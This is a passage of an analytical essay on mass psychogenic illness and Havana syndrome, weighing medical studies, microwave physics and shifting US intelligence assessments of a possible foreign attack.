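The police examined 15,000 cars and found damage on more than 3,000. Nobody had counted pits before April, so we cannot tell from the figure whether anything had changed. A police laboratory official said the reports were 5 per cent hooliganism and "95 per cent public hysteria". The sociologist David Rohall, interviewed in GBH's *The Windshield-Pitting Mystery of 1954* (2015), doubts that hysteria is the right word for people who read the news, checked their cars and found the marks they had read about. He has a point, because the owners' only real mistake was assuming that a pit they had just noticed was new. People can make the same mistake about a common complaint such as a headache or a ringing in the ears.

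### Contagion among friends and strangers

In June 1962, workers at a textile plant in the American South began to complain of nausea, numbness and weakness. They blamed the bite of an insect that had supposedly arrived in a shipment of foreign cloth. The "June bug" outbreak, as it became known, affected 59 women and three men and shut the plant down. Entomologists, hygienists and doctors found nothing in the plant that could have caused the symptoms.

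The sociologists Alan Kerckhoff and Kurt Back found that the workers who fell ill had done more overtime than their healthy colleagues, trusted their supervisors less, and were more often their family's only earner. They and their colleague Norman Miller also asked the affected workers to name their three best friends. Many named one another, but hardly anyone named the first few to fall ill.

The sociologist Granovetter (1973) relates this to research finding that marginal people are often the first to adopt controversial new ideas. A worker with few friends had less standing to lose by complaining of an invisible insect. Once some better-connected women had also fallen ill, the complaint became respectable and spread between friends.

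The friendship data support the diagnosis but do not prove it. Friends may work side by side, so a real insect or a leaking chemical could have produced some of the same clustering. The isolated first cases fit the social explanation better, but there were only a few of them.

In 2020 and 2021, neurologists saw something similar among teenagers who had never met. Girls in several countries suddenly began to jerk their arms, hit themselves and shout words or phrases. Isobel Heyman and colleagues reported in 2021 that London clinics used to receive four to six such referrals a year and were now receiving three or four a week. The symptoms looked like the popular idea of Tourette syndrome, but Tourette's usually begins gradually at about age six, with small movements such as blinking, and affects more boys than girls.

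In *Stop that! It's not Tourette's but a new type of mass sociogenic illness* (2022), Kirsten Müller-Vahl and colleagues described patients in Germany who they thought were copying the movements and phrases of Jan Zimmermann, a young man with Tourette's who had a very popular YouTube channel. One of the phrases was "flying sharks". Some patients recovered completely soon after doctors told them they did not have Tourette's.

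The shared phrases are unusually good evidence because they don't depend on failing to find another cause. A purely neurological disorder would hardly make unconnected teenagers shout the same odd words as a man on YouTube. But the phrases don't show that watching him was enough to cause tics, since his audience was enormous and very few viewers developed them. Many of the young people in these clinics were already anxious or depressed, and the pandemic had closed their schools. It is hard to tell how much a screen causes an illness and how much it shapes one that was already developing, and the same problem arises in interpreting delusions among chatbot users. Zimmermann did not choose these viewers or want them to copy him, so if his videos contributed, they disrupted people without controlling them.

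### The Pokémon broadcast

On the evening of 16 December 1997, an episode of the Japanese cartoon *Pokémon* showed an explosion as red and blue frames that alternated about 12 times a second for several seconds. Flicker at that rate can make large groups of brain cells fire at the same time, and this can develop into a seizure in people with photosensitive epilepsy. About 1 person in 5,000 is susceptible, according to *Dennō Senshi Porygon*, an account named after the episode.

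Almost 700 people, most of them children, went to hospital that night with convulsions, loss of consciousness and similar symptoms, according to Epilepsy Magazine. Benjamin Radford, who investigated the case, told Vice that about 600 children were genuinely ill in this first wave. In a second wave, about 12,000 children who had not gone to hospital reported mild symptoms. A survey in Saitama Prefecture found that about 1 child in 20 had headaches, dizziness or similar symptoms. Japan's health ministry put the figure at 10.4 per cent of viewers.

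The flicker almost certainly caused most of the first wave. Science-Based Medicine's *How to Approach Psychogenic Symptoms* notes that the risk of a seizure depended on the rate and duration of the flashes, and on whether a child had watched in a dark room or close to the screen. Illness therefore varied with exposure, which it had not done in Tennessee.

Photosensitive epilepsy cannot explain the second wave. It affects 1 in 5,000 people, so an audience of 3.5 million would include 700 susceptible viewers, about as many as went to hospital. To account for symptoms in 10.4 per cent of viewers, the condition would have to be about 500 times as common as it is. Radford and Bartholomew therefore attribute most of the reports in *Pokémon Contagion* to mass psychogenic illness, set off by dramatic news coverage of the real seizures. Radford adds in *Cartoon Seizures* that accounts of thousands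 of victims appeared only after the story had been in the news and children had talked about it at school.

That timing fits, but a child who felt slightly sick that night might not have mentioned it until somebody asked. Flashing lights give some people without epilepsy sore eyes or a headache, and a few viewers fell ill while watching replays of the scene on the news. Nobody surveyed children who had watched something else that evening, so some of the 12,000 may have had headaches unrelated to the broadcast. News coverage apparently multiplied the number of children who felt ill, or at least the number who reported it, but the share due to belief alone is unknown.

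Epilepsy Magazine calls the incident a classic example of photosensitive epilepsy, and Radford calls it mass hysteria. Each description fits one of the two waves. A psychogenic explanation for most of the cases would not have ruled out harm in the rest, and the same may be true of Havana syndrome.

### Mistakes in both directions

In the early 1950s, the Fore people of the New Guinea highlands were dying of a disease they called kuru. Patients trembled, lost their balance and sometimes laughed uncontrollably. Most were women and children, and the Fore blamed sorcery. Ronald Berndt, an anthropologist working in the area, thought the illness was a psychosomatic reaction to fear and upheaval. In 1966, Carleton Gajdusek and colleagues reported that chimpanzees had developed kuru after injections of brain tissue from people who had died of it. The cause was an infectious protein that the Fore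 passed on by eating their dead relatives at funerals. Kuru killed more than 2,000 people. The criteria used in Tennessee would have counted strongly against Berndt's explanation, because kuru patients grew steadily worse and died.

The cause of a 1955 outbreak at London's Royal Free Hospital is still disputed. According to Time's *Mass Hysteria* (1970), the outbreak grew from five patients to more than 100 within two weeks and closed the hospital. Fifteen years later, two psychiatrists reviewed the records without speaking to any patients and concluded that it had been hysteria. Doctors now usually connect it with chronic fatigue syndrome, also called myalgic encephalomyelitis, but nobody has identified an infection or poison that caused the outbreak.

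Doctors also make the opposite mistake. In a school outbreak that The Hospitalist describes, more than half of the patients had taken epilepsy drugs, although brain recordings from four of them showed that their seizures were not epileptic. The symptoms mostly cleared up over a two-week school holiday. In Tennessee, the search for a poison took more than 3,000 hours of work, yet rumours of a government cover-up persisted. Jones and colleagues warn that a vigorous investigation may reinforce such suspicions. In *Responding to Mass Psychogenic Illness*, Simon Wessely, a psychiatrist who had also worked on the phone-signal reviews, writes that firmly telling the public that symptoms are probably psychological may stop them spreading, but may also alienate the people who already have them.

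Nobody knows how often either mistake happens. Berndt's mistake came to light because kuru kept killing people until researchers found the cause. If a mild poison had made a few dozen factory workers dizzy for a day and then dispersed, investigators who blamed hysteria might never have discovered their error.

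## Medical and physical evidence on Havana syndrome

On 30 December 2016 a CIA officer went to the health office at the American embassy in Havana with a headache, trouble hearing and a sharp pain in one ear. He said the symptoms had begun after he heard a strange noise at home. Over the next few months, colleagues reported similar experiences.

Most of those affected described a loud grating, chirping or piercing noise that seemed to come from one direction. Some felt pressure or vibration, as if driving with a car window partly open. These episodes lasted between 20 seconds and half an hour, and relatives or guests in neighbouring hotel rooms did not have the same symptoms. The Associated Press reported that one diplomat woke to a grinding noise in his hotel room. It stopped when he moved a few feet from the bed and returned when he lay down again. After the episodes, people had headaches,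 dizziness, blurred vision, ringing in the ears, poor sleep and trouble concentrating, in some cases for years.

By June 2018 there were 26 American cases from Cuba. Diplomats in Guangzhou, China, began reporting symptoms that spring, and more reports later came from Vienna than from any city except Havana. Press counts rose to about 130 people in May 2021 and more than 1,000 by early 2022. CBS News' *Lawmakers allege federal agencies downplayed medical symptoms of "Havana syndrome"* puts the current figure at more than 1,400 federal officials, and New India Abroad's *NIH chief Bhattacharya welcomes retraction of Havana Syndrome assessment* gives more than 1,500 cases worldwide.

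Doctors had examined the early Havana patients and thought their cases belonged together. The later totals also include people whose symptoms turned out to have ordinary causes, so they do not track the spread of a single illness. In September 2021 the US defence secretary asked everyone in his department to report possible incidents. That request would have raised the count even if nothing new was happening, just as Seattle's drivers found more windshield pits once they looked for them. By July 2024, 334 people had qualified for treatment in the military health system, according to *Havana Syndrome* (2024), a report by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress.

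### What doctors found

Doctors at the University of Pennsylvania published the first detailed study of the syndrome in the medical journal JAMA. *Neurological Manifestations Among US Government Personnel Reporting Directional Audible and Sensory Phenomena* (2018) describes 21 of the 24 people the State Department suspected had been exposed. Seventeen had abnormal results on tests of the balance system, 16 on tests of thinking and memory, and 15 on tests of eye movement. Three had moderate to severe hearing loss, and 14 were off work. The doctors concluded that the patients "appeared to have sustained injury to widespread brain networks" although none had suffered a blow to the head.

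The study had no comparison group, and nobody had tested the patients before they fell ill. The doctors knew whom they were examining and saw the patients an average of 203 days after the incidents. Good Morning America attributed the delay to the State Department, which did not convene a panel of medical experts until July 2017. An editorial in the same issue of JAMA raised several of these objections and noted that other disorders could produce the same symptoms.

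The psychologists Sergio Della Sala and Roberto Cubelli objected that the paper set the threshold for impairment at the 40th percentile, so 40 per cent of healthy people would count as impaired on any one test. A healthy person who took ten independent tests would have about a 0.6 per cent chance (0.6 to the power of ten) of passing them all. Real tests overlap, so the true chance would be higher, but the cut-off could still make almost anyone look impaired on at least one test. This objection does not apply to the balance and eye-movement results.

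The Penn researchers' second paper, *Neuroimaging Findings in US Government Personnel With Possible Exposure to Directional Phenomena* (2019), did have a comparison group. It compared brain scans of 40 patients and 48 healthy people. On average, the patients had 27 cubic centimetres (about 5 per cent) less white matter, the tissue that carries signals between parts of the brain. Their scans also showed weaker connections within the networks for hearing and spatial vision, but no significant difference in the network for planning and self-control. The researchers called the clinical importance of these differences uncertain. The lead author, Ragini Verma, argued in Penn Today's *Brain matter altered in U.S. personnel who developed neurological symptoms in Cuba* that the affected areas matched the patients' symptoms, and that the differences remained when the team left out people with a history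 of brain injury.

Two other teams found unusual results. *Distinctive Convergence Eye Movements in an Acquired Neurosensory Dysfunction* reports that a test of how the eyes and pupils respond to depth could tell Havana patients from healthy people and from people with recent concussion, with more than 91 per cent accuracy. The researchers tested the patients soon after their incidents, which the Penn team could not do, but the group was small and the test still needs to be tried on new patients. Aristi, Kamintsky and colleagues (2022), in *Symptoms reported by Canadians posted in Havana*, linked the symptoms of Canadian diplomats to a lower density of white matter fibres. Some members of that team had earlier suspected insecticides, which Havana was spraying heavily against mosquitoes, so an abnormal scan may be evidence of harm without being evidence of a weapon.

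The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, then ran two larger studies, which JAMA published in March 2024. Leighton Chan's team gave hearing, balance, vision, memory and blood tests to 86 people who had reported incidents and 30 healthy people in similar jobs. The groups differed in only a few ways. The patients had more fatigue, depression and post-traumatic stress. They also had worse balance, which the tests confirmed. According to epocrates, 24 of the 86 had functional neurological disorders, in which the brain works abnormally without visible damage. The most common was a persistent dizziness that can follow either an injury or psychological distress, so the diagnosis does little to show which of the two came first.

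The second study, *Neuroimaging Findings in US Government Personnel and Their Family Members* (Pierpaoli, Nayak and colleagues, 2024), compared brain scans of 81 of these patients with scans of 48 healthy people, 29 of whom had similar jobs. A brain scan yields many measurements, and about one in 20 will look abnormal by chance at the usual threshold. After correcting for this, the researchers found no significant differences between the groups and could not reproduce the earlier imaging result. Repeat scans of 49 patients gave almost identical readings, which suggests that the measurements were reliable and that no damage was developing.

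The NIH studies are better evidence than Penn's on whether these patients as a group have lasting brain damage, because they were larger and had better-matched comparison groups. But a group average can miss injuries in a few people. If 8 of the 81 patients had each lost 27 cubic centimetres of white matter, the average would fall by less than 3, well within the Penn comparison's margin of error of more than 10 either way. Injuries might also have healed before the scans. Some patients were scanned within 14 days of an incident, but half were scanned 80 days or more afterwards. In a release carried by Medical Xpress (2024), the NIH acknowledged that physical signs of an external cause might have faded or might be undetectable with current methods.

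Mark Zaid, a lawyer for more than two dozen patients, told Scientific American for its article *People with ‘Havana Syndrome’ Show No Brain Damage or Medical Illness* that people had seen taking part in the studies as a condition of getting treatment. Chan strongly disputed this. A former CIA officer then accused the agency of forcing him to join, which it denied. An NIH inquiry found no coercion by NIH staff, but the NIH stopped the research in September 2024 because participants had felt pressure from outside the institute. Such pressure is a serious ethical breach and may have affected who took part and how they answered questionnaires, but it could not have made a damaged brain look normal on a scan.

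The intelligence agencies' interpretation of the research is also disputed. Their 2023 assessment, which called foreign attacks "very unlikely", appeared a year before the NIH papers. After the government withdrew it in 2026, Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, said that it had mischaracterised a study still under way, according to New India Abroad. He added that the NIH had not designed the study to determine whether a foreign adversary or external mechanism was responsible. In 2024 Chan had said that nothing in the medical results contradicted the assessment. Both men can be right, since a normal scan is consistent with either no attack or an attack that left no mark.

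### The recorded sounds

Some of the Americans in Havana recorded what they heard, and the Associated Press released one recording in October 2017. In January 2019 the biologists Alexander Stubbs and Fernando Montealegre-Z reported that it matched the call of the Indies short-tailed cricket in pitch, pulse rate and the pattern within each pulse. The recorded pulses were less regular than those of a cricket outdoors, but when the biologists played a cricket's call through a loudspeaker indoors, the echoes produced the same irregularity.

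JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, had reached a similar conclusion in a secret report the year before. Its members analysed recordings from eight of the first 21 incidents and judged that insects had most likely made the sounds. For two of the eight, they identified the same cricket with high confidence. They also thought that no single source of sound or microwaves could have produced both the recordings and the reported injuries.

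The match is strong evidence that some frightened people recorded an insect. It is much weaker evidence about the incidents that nobody recorded, or those in which people felt only pressure. A cricket's call also does not damage hearing. A sound that microwaves produce would arise inside the listener's head, where a phone's microphone could not pick it up, so the recordings are not good evidence for or against a microwave weapon. JASON noted that an adversary might have played harmless sounds to disguise some other method of attack, but this explanation requires an undetected weapon as well as the decoy.

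### How microwaves can make a sound

The microwave auditory effect is real. Dagro, Wilkerson and colleagues (2021) write in *Computational modeling investigation of pulsed high peak power microwaves* that Allan Frey discovered it in 1961, when people up to hundreds of feet from a radar transmitter heard clicks, buzzes or chirps.

The effect begins when a microwave pulse, lasting perhaps a few millionths of a second, enters the head. Tissue absorbs part of the energy and warms by about a millionth of a degree. The warmed tissue expands slightly, but too fast for the surrounding tissue to move out of the way, so the pressure rises. A pressure wave travels through the head and reflects off the skull. When it reaches the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that detects sound, the person hears a click. A rapid series of pulses can sound like a buzz or a chirp. No sound passes through the air, so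 a person just outside the beam would hear nothing.

The pulse has to be short because the pressure starts to escape from the heated tissue at the speed of sound. At a frequency of 1 gigahertz, microwaves heat a layer of tissue about 1.9 centimetres deep, which sound crosses in about 13 millionths of a second. A pulse much longer than that produces sound less efficiently. For shorter pulses, the loudness depends on the energy in each pulse, and the pitch, usually between 7 and 10 kilohertz, depends mainly on the size of the head. The Havana cricket calls at about 7 kilohertz, so a listener could easily confuse the two sounds.

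Foster, Garrett and Ziskin (2021), in *Can the Microwave Auditory Effect Be “Weaponized”?*, put the threshold for hearing a click at roughly 0.02 to 0.4 joules per square metre. They give the example of an engineer who stood in the main beam of an old military radar, 45 metres from the antenna. Each pulse delivered about 0.3 joules per square metre in 6 millionths of a second, so

peak power = energy ÷ duration = 0.3 ÷ 0.000006 = 50,000 watts per square metre

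This is about 50 times as intense as full sunlight, but each pulse is so short that it carries only as much energy as sunlight delivers in 0.3 milliseconds. According to Foster and colleagues' model, each pulse would warm the tissue by about 1.5 millionths of a degree and raise the pressure by about 1.5 pascals. The engineer called the sound "obvious and distracting but not distressing".

The microwave theory can explain how one person might hear a noise that nobody else in the house noticed, and why it stopped when he moved. It explains less well why many of the Havana patients heard the sound coming from a particular place, since Frey's subjects usually placed it inside or just behind their heads, whichever way they faced.

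### From a click to an injury

A weapon that injured the brain would need far more power than one that made a noise. Dagro and colleagues, mostly from US military laboratories, simulated what single microwave pulses would do to a head. The table compares their results for pulses lasting 5 millionths of a second with the engineer's case.

| Pulse | Peak power (watts per square metre) | Energy per pulse (joules per square metre) | Effect |
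|---|---|---|---|
| Old radar at 45 metres | 50,000 | 0.3 | Audible sound |
| Simulated, with known technology | 10 million | 50 | Pressures near the low end of impacts in American football |
| Simulated, stronger | 15 million | 75 | Pressures comparable to football impacts |
| Simulated, extreme | 100 million | 500 | Possible bubbles in brain tissue |

Pressures comparable to those in football required about 250 times as much energy per pulse as the engineer received. Even then, the comparison with football may exaggerate the danger, because the simulated pulses stretched brain tissue by less than a tenth of the amount that usually injures it, and the pressure was very brief. Dagro and colleagues say that their findings are not clinically conclusive and that nobody has established that high-power microwave systems harm people. One experiment found that intense pulses impaired rats' thinking,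 but nobody has replicated it.

Foster and colleagues think that pulses from a weapon at the limit of known technology would probably not damage the brain but might disturb the balance organs in the inner ear. That could explain sudden dizziness and nausea, but it would not by itself explain years of memory trouble unless the attack set off a lasting functional disorder of the kind the NIH found.

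A microwave weapon would also be hard to conceal. The old radar's antenna was 37 metres wide. Dagro and colleagues calculate that an 8-megawatt source with a highly focused antenna could deliver 10 million watts per square metre at a distance of 25 metres. But an antenna that focused 1 GHz waves so tightly would need to be almost 10 metres across, and the pulses might disrupt or damage nearby electronics. Shorter waves need smaller equipment and interfere less with electronics, but they do not penetrate the skull well. In *Can the microwave auditory effect be "weaponized"?* (2023), Foster and his colleagues call the practical difficulties of a stealthy attack daunting. They also acknowledge that much of the relevant technology is classified, so the public literature cannot rule out a smaller device, such as the one American agents reportedly bought and the Pentagon has been testing.

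### The Moscow embassy

Americans had good reason to take the idea of a beam seriously. From 1953 until at least 1976, the Soviet Union aimed microwaves at the US embassy in Moscow from nearby buildings. The signal was weak, with its strongest readings below 0.2 watts per square metre, less than a 200,000th of the peak power in the engineer's radar beam.

American officials did not know what the beam was for, and some feared it was meant to change how the staff behaved. In 1965 the Pentagon's research agency began Project Pandora, a secret programme that exposed monkeys to a copy of the signal. Its manager, Richard Cesaro, thought early tests showed that the signal affected how the animals performed trained tasks. Scientists who reviewed the data in 1969 found no convincing evidence of such an effect, and the programme soon ended. Officials later thought it more likely that the Soviets were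 trying to jam American listening equipment or operate their own bugs.

The government did not tell embassy staff about the beam until 1976. It then paid Abraham Lilienfeld, an epidemiologist at Johns Hopkins University, to study their health. He compared 1,827 people who had worked in Moscow with 2,561 from other American posts in Eastern Europe and found no convincing evidence that the microwaves had harmed anyone. The Moscow staff did report more depression, irritability and trouble concentrating, but the difference was largest among those with the least exposure, which suggests that worry or the strain of life in Moscow was the cause.

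Lilienfeld's comparison of the Moscow embassy with other embassies would reveal nothing if the Soviets had also beamed microwaves at the others, a weakness the epidemiologist Mark Elwood discussed in a 2012 review. Lilienfeld also studied exposure to a weak signal over years, not to a few intense pulses. The Moscow case makes it more believable that a government would secretly beam microwaves at diplomats, but it adds almost nothing to the evidence that doing so makes them ill.

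### Two panels and a psychogenic explanation

Two expert panels took the microwave theory seriously. The State Department asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to consider possible causes. Their committee, led by the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, compared microwaves with chemicals, infections and psychological causes. In December 2020 it judged directed, pulsed radio energy the most plausible explanation for the distinctive early symptoms, though it called every possible cause speculative. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of Illness in U.S. Government Employees and Their Families* (2020), clinicians gave the committee aggregated summaries of the patients' histories and tests, so it could not check whether the patients whose symptoms began suddenly were the same ones who had abnormal test results. The committee also did not know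 about JASON's secret report, which had cast doubt on microwaves two years earlier.

The second panel, which the intelligence agencies convened, had access to classified information and reported in February 2022. It focused on cases with four features: a sudden sound or pressure, sometimes on one side of the head; other symptoms, such as vertigo or ear pain, at almost the same moment; a strong sense of place or direction; and no known medical or environmental cause. The panel found that pulsed radio energy could plausibly explain these cases, as could ultrasound, but only at close range. It concluded that psychological and social factors alone could not account for the four features together.

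"Plausible" here means that microwaves could have produced such symptoms, but neither panel had a measurement showing that they did. The panel's choice of cases also weakens its argument. Among more than a thousand reports of headaches, dizziness and odd noises, some will match the microwave auditory effect by coincidence, and the panel selected cases by features that favour those matches. JASON looked at the later reports as well and in 2022 found ordinary explanations for 80 to 90 per cent of them. It thought microwaves "highly unlikely" for the rest, but could not conclusively exclude frequencies between 500 MHz and 30 GHz, and complained that the data on these cases were poor.

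The main rival account comes from Robert Bartholomew, the sociologist who studied the Seattle windscreens and the *Pokémon* broadcast, and Robert Baloh, a neurologist at the University of California, Los Angeles. In a 2020 book they argued that Havana syndrome was a mass psychogenic illness. On their account, intelligence officers who expected harassment in a hostile country heard crickets and connected the noise with symptoms that are common in any workplace. Colleagues believed these officers because of their high status. Official warnings and news reports then spread the idea to other embassies, where people applied it to migraines, inner-ear disease and stress.

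Their best evidence is the cricket recordings and the pattern of spread. ProPublica reported in 2018 that dozens of people asked for medical checks after a March 2017 meeting in which the ambassador told American staff in Havana about the incidents. According to Scientific American, as people searched for a mechanism, reporters wrote first of sonic weapons, then of microwaves and later of pulsed microwaves, while the symptoms stayed much the same. An FBI behavioural unit that visited Havana also diagnosed mass psychogenic illness, but it relied on earlier interviews and did not speak to any patients.

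The psychogenic account is weakest for the first few cases. These officers fell ill before the syndrome was famous, and several said their symptoms began suddenly in a particular location. Their symptoms lasted for months or years, whereas the Tennessee pupils mostly recovered overnight. The Penn doctors also noted that many patients wanted to keep working even when advised to take sick leave. Bartholomew and Baloh can reply that the first officers worked closely together, and that functional dizziness can last for years in people who badly want to be well. Their account is therefore possible for the early cases, but nobody has shown that either fear or a beam caused them.

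Belief and ordinary illness probably explain most of the 1,400 or more reports, since JASON could account for so many and the NIH found so little physical difference. The cause of a handful of early incidents remains unsettled. Kenneth Foster, who doubts the brain-injury theory, said in 2024 that the possibility of a microwave attack "still gives me pause", because the technology exists to frighten someone without acutely harming them.

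Better evidence would require measurements made during an incident or very soon afterwards. Relman has called for a surveillance system to detect new cases early. Chan worries that watching diplomats for symptoms would add to their stress and cause more of the persistent dizziness he found in his patients. Automatic detectors for strong radio pulses would avoid much of that risk because they do not depend on asking people how they feel.

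## Intelligence judgements on Havana syndrome and their reversal

An attack leaves traces outside the victim's body, because someone has to build the weapon, carry it within range and report back. A spy agency might intercept a message or recruit someone who knew of the plan. American intelligence agencies spent years looking for such traces, and most twice concluded that a foreign attack was very unlikely. In June 2026 the government withdrew both conclusions.

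### What "very unlikely" meant

An intelligence assessment is a judgement that analysts reach by weighing secret reports and published research. Seven agencies contributed to the assessments of Havana syndrome, under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the CIA and the other American intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to use all relevant information, consider rival explanations, ignore what policymakers would like to hear, and identify evidence that would change their conclusions.

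They must also keep likelihood separate from confidence. "Very unlikely" means a probability of 5 to 20 per cent, "unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 per cent. Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind the number are. A forecaster might give a 10 per cent chance of rain after studying the radar or after glancing at the sky, but she should have much more confidence in the estimate based on the radar.

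"Very unlikely" is therefore weaker than it sounds. An ambassador told of up to a one-in-five chance that a foreign state had injured her staff would hardly consider the matter closed. The agencies did not use the scale's lower category, "almost no chance", which covers probabilities of 1 to 5 per cent.

In January 2022, interim findings had rejected the idea that Russia or another adversary was running a global campaign, but left some cases open. The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023) went further. Five agencies judged it very unlikely that a foreign adversary was responsible, two with moderate-to-high confidence and three with moderate confidence. The other two judged it only "unlikely", with low confidence because of gaps in the intelligence.

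The agencies had investigated hundreds of incidents, looking for suspicious people near the scene and for a pattern in who fell ill. In some key cases they had comprehensive information about the location but found no sign of an adversary. One agency found this less persuasive than the others did, because American intelligence had failed to detect some adversaries' activities. The agencies found no credible evidence that an adversary had a weapon that was causing the incidents, although two considered radio waves a plausible cause. Relying partly on early data from the NIH studies, they noted that the medical evidence no longer pointed to a common injury.

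The majority thought existing medical conditions, ordinary illnesses and environmental factors probably explained the symptoms. They said some discoveries would make them reconsider, such as a device that caused the reported effects and that an adversary was using at the time of the incidents.

### The update of January 2025

In the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025), five agencies kept their earlier judgement and two changed theirs.

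| Agencies | Judgement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Five | Very unlikely that a foreign actor was responsible, or had used a novel weapon to harm even some of those affected | Moderate-to-high (two agencies) or moderate (three) |
| One | Roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a novel weapon or prototype to harm a small number of people | Low |
| One | Roughly even chance that a foreign actor had developed such a weapon, but unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported incidents | Low |

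Later accounts often fail to distinguish between the two dissents. The Washington Times (2026) wrote that both agencies saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor was causing the problems, but only one of them did. According to a CNN report carried by KEYT, former officials identified one dissenter as the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The Washington Examiner opinion column *Rick Crawford drags intelligence community toward Havana Syndrome truth* (2026) names the Army's intelligence command as the other.

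Both dissenting agencies had seen new reports of progress in foreign research on directed-energy weapons, but neither had evidence connecting such a weapon to a particular incident, according to PBS's *U.S. intelligence finds no link between Havana syndrome and foreign power*. All seven agencies agreed that years of work had produced no compelling intelligence showing such a connection. They also agreed that they could not rule out a small number of attacks, because they had been unable to examine every location. The five in the majority thought an attacker was more likely to have used an acoustic device or a non-lethal chemical than a novel weapon.

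With help from analysts new to the subject, the agencies listed four ways they might be wrong. They might have missed a covert operation, or foreign scientists might have made a breakthrough by ignoring Western ethical limits. Common symptoms might have obscured important ones. Finally, the early incidents might have had natural causes but given an adversary the idea of building a device to harass Americans.

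Officials disagreed about how much had changed. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Sean Savett on Anomalous Health Incidents* (2025) stressed that some agencies had changed their judgements and called for more research. An ODNI official played down the change. Mike Turner, who then chaired the House Intelligence Committee, said the evidence showed that a foreign adversary was probably responsible for several of roughly 300 reported cases. Even on Turner's account, nearly all the cases had another explanation or remained unexplained.

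### The device bought in 2024

When the agencies published their update, the government already owned a device that some investigators suspected was the weapon. *Pentagon bought device through undercover operation*, a CNN article by Lillis, Bertrand and colleagues, first reported the purchase in January 2026, citing four unnamed sources. Homeland Security Investigations, a division of the Department of Homeland Security, had bought the device undercover near the end of the Biden administration, with Pentagon money. Two sources said it cost "eight figures", meaning at least $10 million. One said that it produced pulsed radio waves, contained some Russian parts and could fit in a backpack.

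The Pentagon had been testing the device for more than a year, and some officials doubted that it had anything to do with Havana syndrome. CNN could not learn who had sold it, where it was sold or how the government had heard of it.

On 8 March 2026, the television programme *60 Minutes* gave a fuller and more alarming account in CBS News' *U.S. military tested device that may be tied to Havana Syndrome*. Its unnamed sources said the agents had bought the device from a Russian criminal network in 2024, in a mission that cost about $15 million. They said it was silent and programmable, with a range of several hundred feet and a beam that could pass through windows and interior walls. Tests on rats and sheep in a military laboratory had reportedly produced injuries consistent with those of the human patients.

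The sources also described secret security videos. In one, a man with a backpack entered a restaurant in Istanbul where two FBI agents were sitting with their families, and everyone at the table suddenly clutched their heads. In another, two people collapsed on a staircase in the American embassy in Vienna.

If these descriptions are accurate, the videos are important evidence, because it is harder to blame a migraine or an inner-ear problem when several people react at once. But no outsider has been able to check them. The correspondent, Scott Pelley, told viewers of the device, "It's classified. We didn't see it." The reporters attributed their account of the videos to people who had described the scenes to them. No one has published what was in the man's backpack, or how much footage investigators searched before they found these two scenes.

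The animal tests raise similar problems. The public does not know how many animals the laboratory used, how far they were from the device, or whether a control group was handled the same way with the device switched off. A rat beside the antenna might absorb far more energy than a diplomat across the street. In January 2025 the agencies had written that most laboratory research on radio waves had found no harmful effects, and that recent, limited studies had given mixed preliminary results. They had also chosen to consider only published findings, which would have excluded secret tests of the device.

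A backpack-sized weapon is hard to reconcile with the published physics, because a beam needs enormous power and a large antenna to injure the brain through pressure. One of CNN's sources called this a core question. The sources for *60 Minutes* said the device needed relatively little power because its software shaped the pulses in an unusual way. David Relman, who led both expert panels, told the programme that pulses can stimulate electrically active tissue such as the brain and heart. That would be a different mechanism and might require less power, but nobody has publicly demonstrated that a portable device can injure people this way from across a street.

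CNN and *60 Minutes* agree on the purchase, the pulses and the Russian parts, and give consistent figures for the cost. That makes the purchase itself quite credible, although the same officials may have spoken to both. The government also briefed the congressional intelligence committees about the purchase.

Even if the sources' whole account of the device is true, it would meet only half of the condition the agencies set in 2023. The device would cause the kind of injuries reported, but nobody has said publicly when it was made or whether a foreign service used one before 2024. By then the news media had been writing about secret beam weapons for seven years, so criminals may have built one expecting somebody to buy it.

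### The case against Russia

The most specific accusation is against Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. *60 Minutes*, the Russian dissident outlet The Insider and the German magazine Der Spiegel made it jointly in 2024, in CBS News' *Havana Syndrome mystery continues*. They traced the travel and communications of Russian operatives and placed one of them near the wife of a Justice Department official at about the time she was injured. They also obtained a document connecting research on "non-lethal acoustic weapons" with a payment to one of the unit's officers. In March 2026, The Insider's *The biggest cover-up of my adult life* presented further evidence and accused the CIA of covering the matter up.

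Russia denies any involvement. In January 2025 an ODNI official said that the agencies had checked the incidents in the *60 Minutes* report and that they, in the Miami Herald's words, "did not pass scrutiny". The accusers reply that the checks were flawed. *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026) reports that three former officers told them investigators had dismissed a CIA cable confirming that a suspected operative had travelled to Tbilisi, Georgia, in the relevant period. Former CIA director William Burns has denied that there was a cover-up.

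The presence of a Russian operative is hard to interpret without knowing how often operatives were nearby when nobody fell ill. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that an officer of the unit was in or near a typical posting on 5 days in every 100. An officer would then have been nearby in about 15 of 300 incidents by chance alone. Three or four such cases would therefore not be unusual, but an officer near half of all the incidents would be very strong evidence. The payment document shows that someone in the unit was interested in weapons of a related kind, but not that anyone built or used a microwave weapon.

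The Pentagon may be able to make a better comparison. Biddle (2026), in *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies*, reports that the Pentagon's Havana syndrome team is using Anomaly 6, a company that buys location data from millions of mobile phones, to "identify actors and activities of interest" under a contract worth nearly $6 million. This data could show where suspects went on days with and without an incident, provided that trained spies carried traceable phones.

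### Why the government withdrew its findings

On 19 March 2026 Rick Crawford, Turner's successor as chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, asked the heads of five agencies whether the 2025 assessment should be retracted. Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, and the heads of the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency said yes. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, deferred to Gabbard's review, although Global News' *‘Havana syndrome’ report doubting foreign role was flawed* described the officials as unanimous. The Washington Examiner's columnist, who is convinced that Russia is to blame, doubted that the directors would have rebuked their own agencies so directly "unless they sensed the political wind shifting".

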